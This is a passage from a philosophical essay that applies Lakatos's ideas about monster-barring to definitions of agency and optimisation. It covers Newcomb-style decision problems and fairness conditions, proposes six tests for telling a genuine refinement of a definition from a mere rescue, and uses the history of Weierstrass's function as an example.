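*Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026) studies spots in a simulated chemical reaction that grow and divide, somewhat like cells. It computes whether the blanket screens a spot's internal states from external ones instead of assuming that it does. It also treats a blanket as necessary but not sufficient for the inferential reading, which further requires a smooth relation between the expected internal and external states. Aguilera and colleagues had shown that such a relation can exist in linear systems without any blanket, so the two conditions need separate tests.

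The same paper describes the "Markov blanket trick" objection, according to which someone who draws a blanket after the fact can redescribe any dynamics as inference. As with languages and frames, the remedy is for the modeller to fix the groups of variables before checking whether the blanket screens off the internal variables from the external ones.

*A Matter of Time* (2026) bases agency on organisational closure, a mutual dependence of processes like the one Barandiaran and colleagues required. It also uses Markov blankets and active inference but denies that either is the foundation of its theory. It treats blankets as a way of redescribing systems that already have this organisation, and does not claim that every system with a blanket is alive or an agent. The governor can therefore still be described in terms of free energy without being an agent, because its arms, spindle and valve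 do nothing to maintain one another.

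## Decision problems declared unfair

A theory of rational choice defines a rational agent as one that follows a certain rule for choosing. Critics look for decision problems in which such an agent does badly, as they did with money pumps. A defender can answer that the agent chose correctly and the problem was unfair. Causal decision theorists have said this about Newcomb's problem for almost fifty years, and supporters of functional decision theory, a newer rival, say it about other problems.

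### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised Newcomb's problem, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both that box and a transparent box holding $1,000 ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time has already forecast her choice. The predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the forecast was one-boxing, and nothing if it was two-boxing. The agent knows all this, but not the forecast.

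On average, people who take one box receive 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000, and people who take both receive 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. But the predictor has already filled the boxes. If q is the probability that the million is there, taking one box is worth $1,000,000q, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

Three theories disagree about how to choose:

- Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that she would be most pleased to learn she had chosen.
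- Causal decision theory tells her to choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed everything the act cannot influence.
- Functional decision theory tells her to choose whatever answer would have the best results if her decision procedure gave that answer everywhere someone carries it out or models it.

The causal theory recommends two-boxing, and the other two recommend one-boxing. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) compare the agent and the predictor with two calculators on opposite sides of the world. If both work properly, they must give the same answer to the same sum. Likewise, if the agent's procedure led to two-boxing, a predictor with an accurate model of it would have forecast two-boxing.

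The functional and evidential theories also lead to different choices in another problem. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, usually, cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to the agent and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000. Under the evidential theory, she should not smoke, because smoking would be evidence that she has the lesion. Under the causal and functional theories, she should smoke, because whether she has the lesion does not depend on her decision.

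### Riches for the irrational

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they are not rich if they are so rational. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), Lewis answered that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was not there when they chose, and that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He took this moral from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who argued in 1978 that a good enough predictor can reward irrational choices.

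Lewis accepts that Newcomb's problem is a genuine decision problem and that two-boxers do worse in it, but he denies that the money measures how rational they are. This defence differs slightly from monster-barring, in which Delta denied that the nested cubes were a polyhedron.

Lewis admitted that one-boxers could consistently reject this defence, and called the result a standoff. He also argued that evidential theorists could never use the defence themselves, because nobody could set up a game that rewards only the choice their theory calls irrational. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for people who make that choice. That choice is then good evidence of a million. If making it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.001, the ratio of $1,000 to $1,000,000, the evidential theory recommends it, so it is no longer irrational by that theory.

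Lewis's argument concerns what an agent expects at the moment of choice. In a dialogue in *Riches and Rationality*, a two-boxer reminds a one-boxer of an earlier game in which both boxes were transparent. Someone who can see into the boxes learns nothing more about their contents from her choice, so the evidential theory tells her to take both. The predictor foresees this and leaves out the million. Evidential theorists can therefore tell before the game starts that they will probably leave with only $1,000. Functional theorists take one box even when they can see the million, so the predictor usually puts it there.

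Yudkowsky and Soares agree that some problems reward bad theories. A predictor might, for example, pay a fortune to exactly those people who always choose the option that comes first in the alphabet. But the alphabetical rule leads to bad choices in almost every other problem, so there are independent grounds for calling it irrational. They argue that calling one-boxing irrational assumes the answer to the question in dispute. They also point out that a causal theorist would gladly bind herself to one-box before the predictor made his forecast, but would see no benefit in binding herself not to smoke. Causal theorists accept this, but say that an agent who is still free to choose once the boxes are full should take both.

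### A condition of fairness

Yudkowsky and Soares also need to exclude some problems, since for any decision theory one can invent a problem that penalises agents for following it. They claim that functional decision theory matches or beats its rivals in all "fair" problems. They call a problem fair if the agent has no false beliefs about it and the payoff "depends only on the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand". Behaviour has to include what the agent would do, because Newcomb's predictor responds to a choice the agent has not yet made. An earlier draft explicitly mentioned "actual and counterfactual behavior", according to Schwarz's referee report, which he quotes in *On Functional Decision Theory*.

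If a problem is fair, two agents who would behave identically in it must have the same chance of each payoff, even if they decide in different ways. An evidential and a functional theorist both one-box in Newcomb's problem, and both receive $990,000 on average. Someone who one-boxes because she dislikes transparent boxes receives the same if the predictor is equally accurate about her. Newcomb's problem is therefore fair by this condition.

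Suppose that anyone may pick up a $100 note, but an inspector then fines every functional decision theorist $1,000,000. An evidential theorist who picks up the note gains $100, while a functional theorist who does the same loses $999,900. This problem is unfair because the fine doesn't measure how good anyone's choices are. Excluding such problems has a motive beyond protecting the functional theory, since it would equally protect causal theorists from a fine on causal theorists.

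The words "in the dilemma at hand" are harder to justify. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon puts a million dollars in the opaque box only for people who would two-box in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here, but people who would one-box in the original get $1,000, while those who would two-box get $1,001,000. The condition excludes this game because the payoff depends on behaviour in a different problem. Schwarz sees no reason to call it less fair than the original, since each demon rewards a disposition that the agent can no longer change.

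A reader replied that Newcomb's original problem is much more common than Newcomb's Revenge, though often in a less obvious form. People often decide whether to trust someone by judging whether that person would betray them, while nobody meets the demon in Newcomb's Revenge. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect such problems to matter for AI systems, because programs are easier to copy and predict than people. This is a practical reason for the condition, but it also makes the case for functional decision theory depend on which problems an agent is likely to meet. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, reputation and other people, so fewer situations may have the structure of Newcomb's problem than it seems.

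### A stricter condition

Schwarz's main objection is that causal theorists can accept the wording of the fairness condition and still call Newcomb's problem unfair. They can argue that the payoff depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent does not control. He concludes that Newcomb's problem counts as fair only on a reading "tailored to FDT".

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, makes the difference between these readings precise. He asks which theory a policy-maker should teach everyone to produce the highest average payoff. He assumes, among other things, that a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. He proves that if this holds and everyone's beliefs are correct, the causal theory does at least as well as the evidential one. Newcomb's problem can violate this assumption, because the predictor may detect someone's theory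 from, say, her eye movements. For that problem, Sjölander therefore uses the weaker assumption that if two theories recommend the same act to everyone, the predictor is equally likely to forecast two-boxing under either.

Causal theorists could use the stronger assumption as their definition of fairness, and functional theorists could use something close to the weaker one. Under the weaker assumption, the better theory depends on how the predictor works. Let Δ be the probability of a two-boxing forecast if everyone followed the causal theory, minus its probability if everyone followed the evidential theory. The causal theory does better if

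Δ < $1,000 ÷ $1,000,000 = 0.001.

If the predictor remains 99 per cent accurate whatever people learn, Δ is 0.99 − 0.01 = 0.98. One-boxing then pays 0.98 × $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $979,000 more than two-boxing, which is the difference between the two averages given earlier. If the predictor uses only people's age and education, teaching them a new theory doesn't change its forecasts, so Δ is 0 and two-boxing pays everyone an extra $1,000.

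In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) describes a predictor of this second type, who knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. The predictor doesn't model the agent's reasoning, so functional decision theory apparently recommends two-boxing too. MacAskill counts this against the theory because the appeal of one-boxing originally motivated it. But by Sjölander's measure, two-boxing is the right policy here, so the example is better evidence against always one-boxing in Newcomb's problem than against functional decision theory.

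### The bomb

MacAskill's main counterexample satisfies the fairness condition. An agent who is alone in the universe must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor who died long ago simulated her and put a bomb in the left box only if the simulation chose the right one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying it had predicted she would take the right box.

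According to functional decision theory, the agent should take the box with the bomb, because if her decision procedure chose left, the simulation would almost certainly have chosen left too, and the left-hand box would be empty and free. Under the causal and evidential theories, she should pay the $100. MacAskill thinks that under any acceptable theory, someone who is certain of each option's outcome should choose the best one, and that functional decision theory fails this requirement.

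No one fares worse merely for following a particular theory, because everyone who would take the left-hand box faces the same odds. Before the forecast, someone who would take it even with a bomb in plain view has a 10⁻²⁴ chance of burning, while someone who would not is almost certain to pay $100. Being disposed to take the left-hand box is therefore better in advance, unless death is worse than losing $10²⁶.

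In a comment on the critique, Abram Demski defended the verdict by judging a choice by its expected utility before the agent sees anything, across all the situations the set-up could have produced. He also thought that anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents come to face it, and acknowledged that this might sound like "an unprincipled rejection" of the case. His reply is monster-adjustment, since the bomb becomes one very rare outcome of a larger game in which "left" is the best policy. But he did not invent the rule for the bomb, as Yudkowsky and Soares had already applied similar reasoning to a blackmailer who demands $1,000 to prevent $1,000,000 of damage, and who acts only after predicting that the victim will pay. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time, people who never pay lose $900 on average and people who always pay lose $1,000.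 An agent following functional decision theory therefore refuses to pay, even after receiving the blackmailer's letter.

Another commenter pointed out that MacAskill's description doesn't specify what the simulated agent saw. If she saw an empty left-hand box, she would take it. In that case, an agent who sees a bomb knows that the predictor made a mistake, and under a theory like Demski's she should pay the $100. The alarming verdict follows only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

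The remaining disagreement is about what to measure. Schwarz objects that someone who has already received a blackmail letter cannot choose not to have been blackmailed. He would compare how well agents do once they are in a situation, however they got there, and agents who follow the causal theory generally do best by that test. He admits that he cannot prove it is the right test. MacAskill suggests evaluating acts and agents separately, so that paying a blackmailer can be the right act even if it is better to be someone who never pays. This would divide the concept of a rational agent in two, as Carnap did with probability. Yudkowsky and Soares want a single rule, under which agents always act as they would have committed themselves to act beforehand.

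### The button that kills all psychopaths

In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan published a counterexample to causal decision theory that does not require a predictor. In it, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He is fairly sure that he is not a psychopath, and completely sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Neuteboom explains in *Would You Press a Button that Kills All Psychopaths?* that Egan was not defending evidential decision theory, which he thought had fatal problems too.

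Suppose that a world without psychopaths is worth 10 to Paul, his own death is worth −100, and doing nothing is worth 0. While he expects not to press, he thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that he is a psychopath. The causal theory then values pressing at

0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × (−100) = 8.9,

so it tells him to press. But if he does press, he is a psychopath and dies. Gibbard and Harper's defence does not help, since nobody has arranged to reward irrational people. According to *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* (2019), which defends the theory, cases like this led philosophers to propose many modifications and to reject it altogether.

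One amendment, which Schwarz accepts, permits an act only if it would still have the highest expected utility once the agent had chosen it. Neither of Paul's options meets this condition. If he decides to press, he learns that he is a psychopath and should refrain; if he decides to refrain, he becomes confident that he is not one and should press. Schwarz says Paul should remain undecided, in a state where neither option has the higher expected utility. With the numbers above, the two are equal when the probability p that he is a psychopath satisfies 10(1 − p) = 100p, so p is about 9 per cent. Paul reaches this state when he thinks he has about an 8 per cent chance of pressing.

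Philosophers disagree about whether this is an amendment. Schwarz says that causal decision theory never implied that a rational agent should decide to press. Arif Ahmed, who defends the evidential theory, treats Schwarz's kind of answer as an alternative to the causal theory. Claiming that this answer was always part of the causal theory would be close to monster-barring. But the change is not ad hoc, because deciding to press gives Paul new evidence about himself, and Richard Jeffrey had included a similar test in a version of evidential decision theory by 1983, long before Egan's paper.

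The amendment causes problems in other cases. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a man in Damascus who knows that Death will be waiting for him tomorrow wherever he goes. Surviving is worth $1,000,000 and fleeing to Aleppo costs $1,000. James Joyce's version of causal decision theory leaves him 50.05 per cent likely to stay. He then acts as if he had about an even chance of surviving, although he knows that Death has predicted his choice. He therefore won't pay $1 for a random coin that Death could not predict, even though it would give him a real 50 per cent chance of surviving.

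### Whether each side keeps to its own condition

Ahmed (2010) argues in *Smokers and psychos* that if Newcomb's problem does not refute causal decision theory, Egan's button does not either. A causal theorist who is untroubled by leaving Newcomb's problem with $1,000 could also say that Paul should press the button, and that it is his bad luck to be a psychopath. Anyone who amends the theory for Paul but not for Newcomb's problem needs a reason to treat the two cases differently.

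The table applies the two fairness conditions to the cases so far. It includes a game from a footnote by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which someone has a copy of Fiona, a functional decision theorist, and punishes anyone who does the same as the copy.

| Problem | Does the same behaviour bring the same odds? | Do theories matter only through acts? | Theory that does badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoking lesion | Yes | Yes | Evidential |
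| Newcomb's problem | Yes | No | Causal |
| Fine on functional theorists | No | No | Functional |
| Newcomb's Revenge | No | No | Evidential and functional |
| Copy of Fiona | Yes | No | Functional |
| Bomb | Yes | No | Functional, once the bomb is there |
| Psychopath button | Yes | Yes | Causal, without the amendment |

Causal theorists are consistent when they use the smoking lesion against the evidential theory, because that problem passes even the stricter condition. But Egan's button problem passes it too. Causal theorists could reply with Sjölander's test. If a policy-maker taught everyone to press the button, most of the people pressing it would not be psychopaths, and the average result would be good. That reply changes the case, though, because Egan stipulated that only psychopaths press.

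The functional theorists have more trouble with the copy of Fiona. Whatever she does, her copy does too, so she always loses, while a causal theorist may win. Yudkowsky and Soares call this game intuitively unfair and say that her result should be compared with a causal theorist's result against his own copy. They admit that they do not know how to construct the matching game in general and have no formal criterion of fairness. Their claim about fair problems is therefore exception-barring in which the exceptions are not fully specified, and they added the copy by judgement, as Beta did with the twin tetrahedra. MacAskill is right to complain that they have not defined the class of fair problems, although some restriction is needed.

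### How the predictor works

*When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal, 2026) defends causal decision theory without calling Newcomb's problem unfair. It lists what a genuine Newcomb problem requires. For example, the predictor cannot see the future, and the agent has plenty of time to think after the boxes are filled. She also must not know anything about herself that gives her reason to think the predictor is better or worse at predicting her choice than other people's.

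Under the evidential theory, one-boxing is the better choice whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. At 51 per cent, one-boxers average $510,000 and two-boxers $491,000. Neal argues that a predictor could achieve useful accuracy from ordinary statistical patterns, and he thinks people will see that they should take both boxes when the case is this concrete.

Neal reaches the opposite verdict for a nearly perfect predictor. He argues that such accuracy is possible only if the predictor simulates the agent's thoughts. If a simulation can be conscious, an agent who is deciding cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. Her choice might therefore cause the million to be in the box, so by the causal theory she should take only one box. This is monster-adjustment, because it turns the case that seemed worst for the theory into one that it gets right.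 Neal acknowledges that some people will think the simulation breaks the rules of Newcomb's problem. His argument also requires the simulated agent to care about money that only the original will receive. The commenter who found the gap in the bomb case argued similarly there that a purely selfish agent has no reason to care what she chooses if she is the simulation.

Other recent work still treats Newcomb's problem as a case where the standard theories fail. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) argues that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent the problem's causal structure. Sjölander and Neal instead argue that the answer depends on how the predictor makes the forecast, which the usual statement of the problem leaves out.

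## Telling a refinement from a rescue that only saves the definition

Yudkowsky and Soares excluded both the fine on functional decision theorists and the game against a copy of Fiona. The fine violates a condition they had stated, but the game satisfies it, so they could exclude the game only by calling it unfair. Both exclusions are exception-barring, and calling them that does not show that one is better justified. Monster-barring is not always a bad sign, because Delta's claim that a polyhedron is a surface later became the standard definition.

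Six tests help to separate changes that improve a definition from changes that only protect it:

1. Diagnosis: Does the new clause follow from an account of why the old version failed?
2. Reach: Does it settle cases that nobody had in mind when they wrote it?
3. Even-handedness: Do its supporters apply it to welcome cases as strictly as to unwelcome ones?
4. Losses: Which genuine cases does it exclude?
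5. Wording: Could someone state it without mentioning the verdict they want?
6. Purpose: Does the definition still do the job its author wanted it for?

These tests draw on Lakatos's later work on science, other accounts of ad hoc hypotheses, and attempts to repair the definition of knowledge, but no source proposes them as a set.

### Progressive and degenerating changes

In *Criticism and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1968) described how people who test a single theory against a single set of facts can resolve a conflict by rejecting the theory or by rejecting the facts as "monsters". Suppose a radio telescope finds planets that do not move as a theory of gravity predicts. The observations refute the theory of gravity if astronomers trust the theory of radio-optics behind the telescope, but they refute the radio-optics if astronomers trust the theory of gravity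 instead. Similarly, a definition of agency can conflict with a judgement about whether a bottle cap is an agent, and the conflict alone does not show which to give up.

Lakatos's solution, set out in a 1970 paper, was to judge a series of theories instead of a single one. Each theory in the series adds an assumption to the previous one, or reinterprets its terms, to deal with an anomaly. The series is progressive if each new theory predicts something unexpected and some of these predictions turn out to be true. Otherwise it is degenerating. Lakatos counted Einstein's theory of gravity as progress over Newton's, although both faced anomalies. Einstein's theory explained what Newton's had explained and partly explained Mercury's orbit. It also predicted that light bends near large masses, which astronomers confirmed during eclipses.

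On this view, a change can be ad hoc for any of three reasons:

- It predicts nothing new. Galileo's theory that objects on Earth naturally move in circles ruled out nothing that earlier theories had allowed.
- It makes new predictions, but they all fail. This happened to a theory that Bohr, Kramers and Slater proposed in 1924.
- It makes some successful predictions but belongs to an arbitrary series of patches with no unifying idea. Lakatos thought that much of the social psychology of his time was like this.

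The Teacher's complaint about Delta was closest to the first of these. But a definition alone doesn't predict anything, so the reach test uses new cases instead of new facts. A clause passes if it classifies systems its author had not considered and people have independent reasons to accept that classification.

### Reasons for a new clause

According to a popular account, a hypothesis is ad hoc if the only evidence for it is the evidence that led people to propose it. Schindler's *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* gives counterexamples. A creationist might say that God put fossils in the rocks to test people's faith. If this is a claim about all fossils, every new fossil arguably supports it, but it still seems ad hoc. Conversely, Adams and Le Verrier each proposed an unseen planet in 1845–46 to explain irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. Schindler finds no sign that other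 astronomers considered this ad hoc, even before anyone had discovered Neptune.

He argues instead that a hypothesis is ad hoc if neither the theory it rescues nor any accepted background theory gives a good reason to believe it. Newton's theory gave a reason to expect another planet, because planets disturb one another's orbits. Ptolemy's followers had no such reason for the assumption they used to explain why Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun. They stipulated that the centre of the small circle on which Mercury moves always stays on the line between the Earth and the Sun. In Copernicus's system, the limit follows from Mercury's orbit lying inside the Earth's.

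*Moving Too Fast* sets a stricter standard. A hypothesis that scientists accept because of contrary evidence is ad hoc unless it follows from the core of their theory, the auxiliary assumptions and the evidence taken together. Few of the clauses added to definitions of agency would meet this standard, because most of the definitions have no developed theory behind them.

To pass the diagnosis test, a revision needs a reason of the kind Schindler describes. Flint's requirement that a system recover from disturbances passes, since the old definition failed because it was based on results in only one set of circumstances. The factor of two in Orseau and colleagues' comparison of description lengths fails because their theory gives no reason for that number.

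### Gettier cases and Zagzebski's recipe

Philosophers have been trying to repair the definition of knowledge as justified true belief since Gettier published his counterexamples in 1963. Linda Zagzebski (1994), in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*, explained why each repair met a new counterexample. Her recipe for producing them has two steps:

1. Describe a belief that meets every condition in the definition except truth, and is false only through bad luck.
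2. Change the story so that the belief is true after all, through good luck that has nothing to do with why the person holds it.

In one of Linda Zagzebski's cases, Mary sees a man in her husband's usual chair and concludes that her husband is in the living room. Her eyesight is good, but the man is her husband's brother, who looks very much like him, so her belief is justified but false. If her husband is also in the room, sitting where she can't see him, her belief is true and as well justified as before, but she does not seem to know that he is there.

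Suppose a defender replaces "justified" with "formed by a method that is right 99 times out of 100". Mary may be that good at recognising her husband, and this may be the one time she gets it wrong, so the new definition still fails on the same case. The same kind of counterexample can be built against any condition that a false belief could meet.

A defender can block the counterexample about Mary by requiring grounds that guarantee truth, but people would then know very little about the future or about where their relatives are, so this repair does badly on the losses test. The defender could instead require that the belief not be true by luck. Unless the defender can explain what kind of luck this means, the new clause only restates the verdict that Mary doesn't know, and it fails the wording test.

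A similar recipe works against some definitions of agency. The critic asks what a new clause was supposed to ensure, then describes a system that satisfies the clause but lacks that property. A critic could arrive at the clock in the twitching robot's room by asking what the limit on utilities was supposed to keep out. If critics try this seriously and find no counterexample, that is better evidence for the clause than its success with the cases its author had in mind.

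### Standards, losses and purposes

The radio telescope example also shows why it matters to treat evidence even-handedly. An astronomer who trusts the telescope when it supports her theory of gravity and doubts it when it doesn't will never find out that her theory is wrong. Similarly, a philosopher might deny that the bottle cap is an optimiser because calling it one seems absurd, then dismiss intuitions as unreliable when they count against the definition.

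The losses test comes from another of Lakatos's requirements, that a theory replacing another must explain everything the old one successfully explained. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a geometrical example of an unnecessary loss. Excluding every polyhedron with a tunnel also excludes a cube with a square hole drilled through it, even though that cube satisfies Euler's formula, as the picture frame does without its mitre lines.

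A commenter on *We are confused about agency* similarly argued that any future theory of agents with limited computing power should converge to the existing theory of agents without limits as the limits are relaxed. The post's author replied that this does not show that such a theory exists. The requirement is still a useful check on any theory that is proposed.

Motterlini (2002) argues in *Reconstructing Lakatos* that barring monsters reduces the content of Euler's conjecture until only a "miserable convention" is left, like Alpha's Perfect Definition. The wording test is meant to detect this danger.

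The purpose test has a precedent in Lakatos's criticism of Carnap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Carnap set out to show how facts could partly confirm scientific theories, but each problem he solved led to others, and he ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. The work looked successful, but it was moving away from the original question. Lakatos objected only to exchanging an interesting problem for a less interesting one. A defender of a definition may therefore change its purpose, but should say so and explain why the new purpose is worthwhile.

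### The seven disputes compared

The table applies the tests to one important reply from each dispute. "Mixed" means the reply partly passes or needs a further assumption. These results are judgements, and supporters of the definitions could contest many of them.

| Definition or claim | Counterexample | Reply | Diagnosis | Reach | Even-handedness | Losses | Wording | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
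| An optimiser makes a result far better than it would otherwise be | Bottle cap | Require recovery from disturbances | Pass | Pass | Mixed | Solvers that do not iterate | Pass | Fail |
| An optimiser searches using an explicit objective | Lunar lander | Limit the claim about risk to very capable systems | Mixed | Mixed | Pass | Harm from simple systems | Mixed | Pass |
| An agent acts as if maximising a utility function | Twitching robot | Require the goal to shorten the description | Pass | Pass | Pass | Agents observed making only one choice | Pass | Mixed |
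| An agent that nobody can exploit maximises expected utility | Owner of the egg or album | Add completeness as a condition | Pass | Fail | Pass | Agents with preferential gaps | Pass | Fail |
| An agent would adapt if its actions had different effects | Network with frozen weights | Include the training process | Pass | Pass | Pass | The frozen network by itself | Pass | Mixed |
| Active inference makes something an agent | Steam-engine governor | Reserve apparent agency for strange particles | Mixed | Fail | Pass | None obvious | Pass | Mixed |
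| Functional decision theory does best in fair problems | Copy of Fiona | Call the game unfair | Mixed | Fail | Fail | Games against copies | Fail | Mixed |

The reply about Fiona's copy comes closest to a rescue that only saves the theory, because no stated condition excludes the game. The suggestion that each theory's followers should face their own copies only begins a diagnosis. This criticism applies only to the exclusion of the game. Excluding the fine would be much easier to defend, because one can state the reason without mentioning functional decision theory.

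Flint is only partly even-handed, because he excludes the billiard table even though it meets his definition if the target is "all the balls at rest". His definition fails the purpose test only if it is judged by Filan's purpose. Flint wanted to understand optimisation as a physical process, and his definition serves that purpose better.

### Where the tests conflict

Adding completeness to the coherence theorem is one of the cleanest repairs in the table, because the missing condition is stated neutrally and applied to every agent. It is also one of the least helpful, because the repaired theorem no longer supports the prediction about advanced AI by itself. A mathematician can reasonably call the change a refinement, but anyone making the prediction still has to show that advanced AI will have complete preferences.

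In the dispute about internal search, whether Hubinger's restriction is acceptable depends on what the definition is for. The restriction excludes the lunar lander but keeps the arguments about what training favours. Someone predicting the results of training might accept that trade-off, but a safety inspector should not. "Very capable" must also mean something other than "capable enough to need search", or the restricted claim will be true by definition.

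The clause about strange particles fails the reach test because, under it, the governor again counts as an apparent agent. But the failure is also a point in the clause's favor, since it shows that the clause has enough content to be wrong. A clause can therefore pass the wording test, fail the reach test, and still be more informative than one that avoids every awkward case.

Wording and even-handedness should take priority when the tests conflict. A defender who fails either one can answer any counterexample, so passing the other tests is uninformative. A defender who passes both can reasonably accept some losses on the other tests for greater reach or a clearer purpose. The passes shouldn't simply be added up, because the importance of each test depends on what the definition is for. Diagnosis matters a great deal for a theorem, but much less for an alarm that only has to detect dangerous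 programs without much computation.

### How long a bad exclusion can look right

One mathematical monster shows how slowly the evidence about losses can arrive. Early nineteenth-century mathematicians generally assumed that a continuous curve has a definite slope almost everywhere, and André-Marie Ampère tried to prove this in 1806. In 1872 Karl Weierstrass presented a continuous function that has no definite slope at any point:

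W(x) = Σ aⁿ cos(bⁿπx), for n = 0, 1, 2, …,

where a is between 0 and 1, b is an odd whole number, and ab is greater than 1 + 3π/2, or about 5.71.

If a = 1/2 and b = 13, then ab = 6.5. Each wave is half as high as the one before, so the sum never exceeds 2 and the curve has no breaks. But each wave's steepest slope is 6.5 times that of the one before, rising from about 3 for the first wave to more than 36,000 for the sixth. Weierstrass proved that these slopes do not cancel out.

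Many mathematicians disliked such functions. Charles Hermite wrote to a colleague in 1893 that he turned away from them in horror. A defender of Ampère's claim could have said that "function" had always meant a curve people can draw. This would have excluded almost nothing that physicists then used, and calculus would still have worked in mechanics. By the tests of losses and purpose, the exclusion would have looked sensible for decades.

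Dismissing continuous curves with no definite slope anywhere as "monsters" looked much worse once mathematicians had a theory of Brownian motion, the jittering of small particles in a fluid. Norbert Wiener gave this motion a rigorous mathematical model in 1923. Ten years later, he, Raymond Paley and Antoni Zygmund proved that almost every path in the model is such a curve, so these curves were the normal case in a theory that scientists needed.

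The diagnosis test could have given a warning much earlier. The series that defines Weierstrass's function shows why Ampère's argument failed: waves that add less and less height can still add more and more slope. Excluding the function leaves that failure unexplained. People can apply this test as soon as someone proposes an exclusion, but they may not learn what was lost by it until much later.

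Lakatos accepted such delays in science. He thought that people can recognise an experiment as crucial only long afterwards. As Motterlini reports, he set no time limit for judging a research programme, and he said he could judge what scientists had done but not advise them what to do next.

His method could also mislead people who applied it too soon. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Peter Urbach argued in 1974, with Lakatos's encouragement, that the attempt to explain IQ differences between groups by environment was degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence of large IQ differences between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain. The results in the table may also need revising, especially where a definition excludes systems that people have only recently learned to build.

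### Objections to the tests

It seems reasonable to use an ad hoc definition when nothing better is available, even if it fails the diagnosis test, as long as people keep looking for one that is not ad hoc. Schindler takes this view of scientific hypotheses. He agrees that Planck's quanta of energy were ad hoc when Planck introduced them to account for the radiation from hot bodies. Physicists then worked for decades on a theory that would give good reasons for the idea. The factor of two in Orseau and colleagues' test could likewise be a reasonable temporary measure, but it would become a refinement only if someone explained why the number should be two.

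A different objection comes from conceptual engineering, the branch of philosophy that tries to improve concepts as well as analyse them. Fenner Tanswell defends this approach for mathematics in *Conceptual Engineering for Mathematical Concepts* (2018), where he thinks mathematical concepts often have open texture. If people may choose a concept to suit a purpose, narrowing "agent" to suit a theory seems acceptable.

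The tests allow this, since a concept chosen for a purpose may still serve it badly. They also do not require the new concept to match every earlier judgement. They count against a choice that its author presents as a discovery about what the word always meant. Motterlini likewise emphasises that both restricting and extending a term such as "polyhedron" involve a decision. Delta could have defended his clauses as useful choices, but he would then have had to say what they were useful for.

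In 1978, the logician Solomon Feferman doubted that Lakatos had found a general pattern in the growth of mathematics, because Lakatos had studied only a few episodes in depth and much mathematics develops without a series of counterexamples and repairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that the patterns are not peculiar to polyhedra, and that Lakatos also applied them to nineteenth-century analysis. Two case studies are still a narrow basis for a theory of all mathematics. *Towards an evolutionary account of conceptual change in mathematics* (Mormann 2002) gives concept-stretching a broader role and treats the variation of axioms as the main force behind mathematical change. Mathematicians can vary axioms without a counterexample, so this account may cover some developments that Lakatos left out.

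Feferman's objection has less force against the six tests, because they apply only after someone has changed a definition in response to a counterexample. Using them does not require assuming that research on agency usually advances this way. However, his objection counts against treating every flaw in a definition as a sign that a better one will follow.

The sociologist David Bloor (1978), in *Polyhedra and the Abominations of Leviticus*, explained people's responses to counterexamples by their social setting, drawing on Mary Douglas's anthropological work on how societies treat things that do not fit their categories. He argued that small groups that feel threatened tend to expel anomalies, while competitive and individualistic settings encourage people to use them. If Bloor is right, Delta's behaviour might have more to do with his community than with polyhedra.

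Lakatos had little patience with explanations of this kind. He mocked the suggestion that Einstein opposed Bohr's ideas because he was forty-seven, and repeated Popper's story of a social psychologist who studied a physics seminar without listening to what anyone said. He went too far, since someone can have a social motive for a reply and still be right. For example, a threatened group may exclude an anomaly that really does belong to another theory, so the tests apply to the clause regardless of why someone proposed it.

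Bloor's explanation is a bigger problem for the losses test, because people have to decide which cases are genuine before they can count any as lost. *We are confused about agency* claims that saying "we are confused about agency" signals membership of a particular research culture. A group that hopes to find one deep theory may also come to agree on which systems a definition can safely exclude. Asking outsiders to judge the cases and apply the clause to new ones would help reveal such shared judgements.
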